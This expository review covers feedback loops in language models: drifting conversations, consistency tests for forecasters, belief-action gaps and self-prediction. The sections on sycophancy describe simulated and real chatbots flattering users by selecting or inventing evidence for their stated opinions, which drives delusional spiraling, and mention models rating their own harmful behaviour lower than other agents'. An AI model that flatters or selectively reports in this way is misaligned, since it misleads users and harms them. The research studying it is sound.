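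Once the transcript outgrows the model's context limit, the state is only the part that still fits, so the same state could recur. But if the program picks each word at random and every word has some chance of being picked, the conversation will eventually leave any region it enters. In that case, an attractor can only be a region where conversations stay for a long time.

### What "attractor" means after 20 turns

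In the theory of dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from many starting points, stays in, and returns to after a small disturbance. Ko and Geiping provide some evidence for the first property, since debates on different topics ended in a region typical of the model. Twenty turns are too few to say much about whether conversations stay in that region or return to it after a disturbance. If a conversation covered 5% of the remaining distance to its final region each turn, 36% of the original distance would be left after 20 turns. Opus 4's conversations were often still changing at that point.

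The end regions are also broad. For five of the eight models, the last replies on different topics were more spread out than the first. This rules out a single end point for all topics, though each topic could have its own.

A model might also reach its usual region without any feedback. All the debates begin with a neutral opening, and a model may show more of its own style as it writes more. Researchers could test this by giving different models the same long, human-written transcript and checking whether their next replies already fall in their usual regions. The influence of partners does suggest that the other speaker's text matters. For now, the debates show that knowing which models are talking helps predict how they will sound at turn 20.

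### Counting an echo as fresh evidence

If a person replaces one of the copies, the transcript is no longer the whole state, because the person's beliefs affect what they write next and the transcript only partly shows those beliefs.

Suppose a user thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, then finds a clue that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 1, so the user's confidence rises to 75%. The user then mentions the claim to a chatbot, which agrees in five replies. If the user counts each reply as a new clue of the same strength, the odds become 3⁶ = 729 to 1, and the user's confidence rises to 99.86%.

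But if the chatbot merely echoes the user, it would have agreed even if the claim were false. Its replies then give no information about the claim, and the user's belief should stay at 75%. A user who becomes more confident is treating an effect of their own behaviour as evidence about the world, like the imitating agent that mistakes its own choice for an expert's.

Many chatbots probably fall between an echo and an honest adviser. Suppose a chatbot agrees automatically 60% of the time, and otherwise gives an answer based on fresh evidence that is right 75% of the time. It will agree with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 if the user's claim is true, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 if it is false. Each agreement should multiply the user's odds that the claim is true by only 9/7, so five agreements should raise a 75% belief to 91%. The chatbot will disagree with probability 0.1 if the claim is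 true and 0.3 if it is false, so a disagreement should count 3 to 1 against the claim, just as it would from an honest adviser.

Developers can make the same mistake when they check a system's judgments about its users. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a system that infers a user is anxious and changes its questions and advice as a result. If the user later reports anxiety, the system may have been right, or the user may have adopted its description. Kim suggests comparing users whose system reveals or acts on its inference with users whose system does neither.

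### An ideal reasoner and a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who updates perfectly by the laws of probability. The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulation the claim is true, but the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

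1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random according to their present belief. A user who gives the claim 70% says that it is true 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two new pieces of evidence. Each supports the claim with probability 60%, and would do so with probability 40% if the claim were false.
3. With probability π, the chatbot flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the stated opinion, and it may make this up. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random, truthfully.
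4. The user updates on the report, assuming that the chatbot never flatters.

The chatbot's only goal is to support the user's latest opinion. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of flattery, and counted those in which the user at some point became at least 99% sure that the claim was false.

This was very rare without flattery, became more common as the flattery rate π rose, and happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot always flattered. The increase was statistically significant even at π = 0.1. A chatbot that made up random reports at the same rate misled fewer users, because its errors did not depend on the user's opinions.

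The numbers in the model show why a false belief can sustain itself. A user who is almost certain that the claim is false will nearly always say so, and every flattering reply will agree. An impartial reply will support the false belief 40% of the time. The next reply therefore supports it with probability

π + 0.4(1 − π),

which is above one half when π is above 1/6. Beyond that level, the false belief tends to grow stronger, while below it the true evidence tends to wear it away. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models flattered 50% to 70% of the time, though how well that measurement matches π in such a simple model is unclear.

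The user is ideal only in that they reason perfectly. They start from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial and have no other source of information.

### Whether warnings or true statements are enough

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. In the second simulation, the chatbot could report only true evidence, but it still chose the piece that suited the user. It misled fewer users, but the share it misled still rose with π.

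The same calculation shows how much this helps. At least one of the two pieces points the wrong way with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. A user who is almost certain of the false belief therefore gets a reply that supports it with probability

0.64π + 0.4(1 − π),

which is above one half when π is above 5/12, or about 42%. The restriction raises the threshold from 17% to 42%. But with ten pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one would point the wrong way 99.4% of the time, so the restriction would hardly help. An actual chatbot can usually choose from far more than two facts.

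Another remedy is to warn the user. In the simulation, a warned user knows exactly how the chatbot flatters but not how often, and estimates the frequency while judging whether the claim is true. Far fewer of these users became sure of the false belief. The rate still exceeded the level without flattery when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell from 0.6 upwards because heavy flattery is easy to detect, and a user who detects it mostly stays undecided.

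Bayesian updating limits how often this can happen. A reasoner who starts at 50% and has a correct model of the chatbot will reach 99% confidence in a false belief in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of flattery they consider possible. So in this model a warning removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a small rate would affect many people if a billion use chatbots.

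Combining the two remedies did not remove the effect either. The rate was again low but rose with π, and at π = 0.2 and above it was significantly higher than without flattery. Warned users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that made them up, probably because selection leaves fewer statistical traces.

An on-screen warning gives people much less information than the simulated user has. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others saw it as valid or even welcome.

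### Beliefs that lock in across a population

A chatbot that learns from its users can also pass one person's beliefs on to others. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same number. In every round, each person makes a new, imprecise measurement and combines their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines its data with everyone's estimates. People don't account for the fact that the AI's estimate already includes their own earlier one, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

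Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. One trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂,

which is the feedback strength. If it is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a value that is not exactly right. At a strength of 1.1, fifty trips multiply the weight of an early measurement by 117, so new measurements can't catch up. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, although Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to a larger group.

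The theorem does not give the size of the group's error. Just above the threshold, the final value still averages many rounds of measurements from everyone, so it will usually be close to the truth. The error could be large if trust is so strong that only the first few measurements count, or if the early measurements share a bias.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a text-based simulation. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and another copy played a trusted authority that summarised their opinions and sent the summary back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Because the simulation included no people, the result may reflect how the opinions expressed by copies of this particular model tend to shift when they read one another's text.

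### Evidence from actual users

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and OpenAI's GPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, mainly those about morality, politics and religion. Over time, this variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo.

They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new version of a model replaced an old one, since the new version would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

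Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the variety of messages fell. A new version of the model might, for example, lead people to use it for different tasks. Less variety in messages also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became narrower, firmer or false.

Reports of individual harm are more direct evidence. Chandra and colleagues relay news reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Journalists had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths by late 2025. An accountant with no history of mental illness came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He and another user, Allan Brooks, eventually suspected their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral into delusion. These cases came to light because something went wrong,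 so they don't show how common such harm is. They also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Conversations with chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. Ko and Geiping cite research by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Qiu and colleagues review other experiments in which contact with AI systems amplified people's biases or made their opinions more alike, though these experiments often used artificial tasks such as classifying images.

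None of this evidence measures π or the weights λ₁ and λ₂ for people who use chatbots in everyday life. To test whether feedback loops change what users think, Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, like the one that rearranged Google search results. Chatbot companies could run the same experiments on a larger scale and for longer.

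## Testing a forecasting agent for consistency

A tester can check whether a forecaster's answers to related questions are consistent without waiting to score them against outcomes. If an AI system says there is a 60% chance of a run on a bank and, in a separate session, a 60% chance of no run, at least one answer is wrong whatever happens to the bank.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automated test. A program takes a forecasting question, has a language model write related ones, and puts each to the forecaster separately. The answers should obey ten rules, including these:

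- **Negation:** P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- **Conditional probability:** P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B).
- **Expected evidence:** P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

The expected-evidence rule requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster would give after learning whether B happened. If the forecaster would raise its estimate whether or not B happened, its estimate should already be higher.

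### The profit a trader could guarantee

Forecasts that break these rules let a trader make a guaranteed profit with a set of bets called a Dutch book. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that the bank has a run and a 60% chance that it doesn't. A trader sells the forecaster two tickets at the matching price of 60 cents each, one paying $1 if there's a run and the other paying $1 if there isn't. The trader collects $1.20, pays out $1, and makes 20 cents either way.

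Paleka and colleagues measure violations in a slightly different market. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. Here the best trade moves both prices from 60% to 50%. The trader loses 0.182 on whichever event happens and gains 0.223 on the other, for a guaranteed profit of 0.041. In general, if the forecaster gives A probability q and "not A" probability r, the guaranteed profit is

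−2 log(√(q(1 − r)) + √((1 − q)r)).

The profit is zero when q and r add up to 1. An error of the same size gives a larger profit near certainty. Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, and answers of 89% and 1% add up to 90%. Both totals are off by ten points, but the profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. By that standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini broke the negation rule in more than half of its tests and the expected-evidence rule in nearly half.

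### Coherent forecasters and accurate ones

Paleka and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. All the events with known outcomes happened after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's consistency violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened.

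The correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score varied by rule. For conditional probability, it was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 and −0.36, and for expected evidence, 0.20 and −0.11. Paleka and colleagues note that some of the correlation may arise because better models do better on both measures.

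The researchers also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more coherent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, worked out the trader's best prices and returned those as the corrected forecasts. This reduced violations of the rules the program used, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

A forecaster can obey some of the rules without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question satisfies the negation and expected-evidence rules. It violates the conditional-probability rule, because it gives a 50% chance to two events both happening when its other answers imply 50% × 50%, or 25%.

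In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and answered 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a new session. A program then checked all the answers together, instead of one rule at a time, by searching every combination of bets for the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

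In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The first two add up to 78.33%. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each of them, sell a third of a ticket on the combined event, and keep (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 = 0.011. The answers become coherent if each moves by this same amount, 1.1 percentage points, and no smaller adjustment is enough.

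The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, whose answers therefore needed to move by up to 20 percentage points to become coherent. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar still warn against treating coherence as accuracy, since a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

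Coherence also depended on how the questions were asked. GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when the request included the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and some other irrelevant remarks had larger effects. When it answered all 14 questions in one message, nearly all the incoherence disappeared. Random variation explains little of these differences, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

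### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

An agent also has to revise its beliefs and act on them. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

Pal and colleagues used the records of 767 patients for their first test. A model estimated the probability that a patient had diabetes from some of the patient's measurements, then estimated it again after receiving the rest. The researchers also obtained the model's estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. The root-mean-square gap between the calculated probability and the model's second estimate was about 24 percentage points for Llama and 50 for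 Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra information.

Pal and colleagues had the models answer with a single letter and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two possible letters. They acknowledge that poor methods of measuring confidence could cause some of the inconsistency.

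The second test used 366 open questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A model first gave its probability for an event, then saw a market price and placed a bet. If it thought an event was 30% likely and the price implied 45%, it should have bet against the event. No model bet in line with its own stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the opposite side in most of their bets. GPT-4o and both Gemini models could do the calculation, since they bet perfectly on a fair coin.

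Treating the market price as evidence would be reasonable, but it doesn't explain the results well, because moving an estimate part of the way towards the price would make the bet smaller without changing its side. Chance doesn't explain them well either, since each model mostly chose the same side in two versions of the task. The betting instructions told the models to estimate the probability afresh, so they may have based their bets on a different estimate from the one they had stated.

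Better-calibrated models did not reliably bet more consistently. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25 across four versions of the test, though seven models are too few to establish much.

### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

To calculate the right bet, a tester has to assume what the agent wants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, avoid this assumption by testing whether any preferences could explain a model's decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 20 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in exactly the six who have it. If the model had concluded only that each patient had a 30% chance, no preferences would lead it to pick out those six. It must have used information missing from its stated probabilities.

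Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In one session the model stated a probability, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a strict version of the test, but many of the failures were mild. When the researchers predicted each decision from the stated probability, also using the true diagnosis reduced the prediction error by 23% in the worst case and by less than 5% in nine of the 16 combinations.

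The same models also broke the expected-evidence rule, and those whose decisions more closely matched their probabilities were no better at following it. A developer who wants to predict a model's decisions from its probabilities therefore has to test the decisions too.

A model may describe its situation correctly and still not act accordingly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still tried to move that way.

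They also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices. On these estimates, the value lost by not taking the best available action fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before acting. The estimated beliefs about its position also became less precise, so better knowledge of where it was doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

### Checking its own answers

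Developers often have a model review its own work before anyone else sees it. This is useful only if the model applies the same concepts when it reviews as when it writes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this with 491 concepts in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek Chat. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then solve it. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed properties of the six-yard line on a football pitch, then judged that the line did not have all of them.

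Self-consistency varied widely, and higher self-consistency was not always better. On a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, the more self-consistent models tended to make more of the mistakes, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig accounted for medical knowledge. A model is still consistent if it leaves out a safety warning and then approves the advice without it.

This comparison uses ten models. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes. Much of the association came from one test, in which a model writes an answer with an incomplete justification and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also say they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

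### Predicting its own behaviour

An agent that plans ahead may need to predict what it will do later. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. They had to reply without reasoning first, and the researchers checked the actual answer in a separate session. (If the prediction had stayed in the context, a model could have made it come true by following it.)

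GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time before training on examples of that behaviour, and 49.4% of the time afterwards. To test whether it was only learning from those examples, Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same kind of examples. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. The method failed on longer outputs, such as stories.

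Binder and colleagues took the advantage in self-prediction as evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) relays an objection that models generally predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. The study behind this objection found no advantage for self-prediction beyond the effect of similarity. It covered 21 models, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Binder and colleagues' result meets the test for privileged access, but point out that a model could get it by running through its answer internally, without a separate ability to monitor itself.

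Later results conflict. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models such as GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B predicted their own outputs better than other models did, even without special training. One task was to predict a single word of the answer the model was about to give.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, instead asked models to predict how often they would do something, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They tested six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when the same model was asked about "capable AI agents in general". However, when given only a description of the situation,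 a model predicted a rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI agents in general.

These findings may be compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a property of one answer because the computation that produces the answer also represents that property. No single computation contains the rate at which the model shows a behaviour across many situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed overall.

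Training a model on its own record also creates a feedback loop. When Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, the training changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict, so their self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before training. Binder and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem, and trained the competing models on the behaviour of the model that had already been trained. A model's self-description is accurate after training only if it describes a fixed point, meaning behaviour that doesn't change when the model is trained on the description.

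### Which errors the tests catch in a feedback loop

The imitating agent in the prize-or-frog problem, which treats its own random choice as evidence, passes most of these tests. Before choosing, it gives box 1 a probability of 1/2 of holding the prize. If it opens box 1 it will be certain that the prize is there, and if it opens box 2 it will be certain that it isn't. Each choice has probability 1/2, so its beliefs obey the expected-evidence rule:

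1/2 = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.

The agent's actions also fit its beliefs, since it will bet everything on finding a prize. A trader who charges it $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if the prize is there never loses, but only breaks even when the prize is there, so the profit isn't guaranteed. A calibration check reveals the error, because the agent expects to win every time and wins half the time. Its average squared error is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for an agent that predicts 50%.

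A tester could catch this agent before it opens a box by adding the rule that its choice of box should not change the probability that the prize is in any given box. But the laws of probability do not require this rule, and it would be wrong for an expert who knows where the prize is. The tester therefore has to know how the choice was made to tell whether the rule applies.

A self-fulfilling forecast at a fixed point passes even the calibration test. In the bank-run example, both 10% and 90% pass. Either forecast is also coherent if the newspaper gives "no run" the remaining probability.

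| Test | Imitating agent that always expects a prize | Forecast of 90% that makes itself come true |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to related questions fit together | Passes | Passes |
| Bets fit stated probabilities | Passes | Passes |
| Stated probabilities match frequencies | Fails | Passes |
| Tester sets the output at random and watches what follows | Exposes the error | Exposes the effect |

Published forecasts can fail a coherence test without being wrong if publishing them affects the outcome. For example, "a 90% chance of a bank run" and "a 90% chance of no bank run" add up to 180%, yet each would be accurate if a newspaper published only that one. The negation rule requires the two probabilities to add up to 100%, but it assumes that both forecasts are about the same situation, and here each announcement creates a different one.

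Tests that put every question in a new session remove the loop through the model's context, so they also can't show whether its earlier mistakes would cause new ones in a long conversation. Asking everything in one session restores that loop, but the model's answers can then agree because it copied an early mistake.

To find out whether a forecast affects its outcome, a tester has to vary it, as engineers do when they add noise to live predictions. Suppose the newspaper announces 90% at some banks and 80% at others, chosen at random. If the announcements had no effect, 90% of the banks in each group would have runs. In the bank-run example, announcing 80% lowers the true chance of a run to 82.1%. The tester would need about 150 banks in each group for this difference to be twice its standard error.

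A larger change in the announced probability can be tested with far fewer banks. Announcing 20% would lower the chance of a run to 15.8%, so a handful of banks would be enough to see the effect. But if the newspaper normally announced 10%, the equally informative experiment would mean announcing 90% at a few banks, most of which would then have a run.
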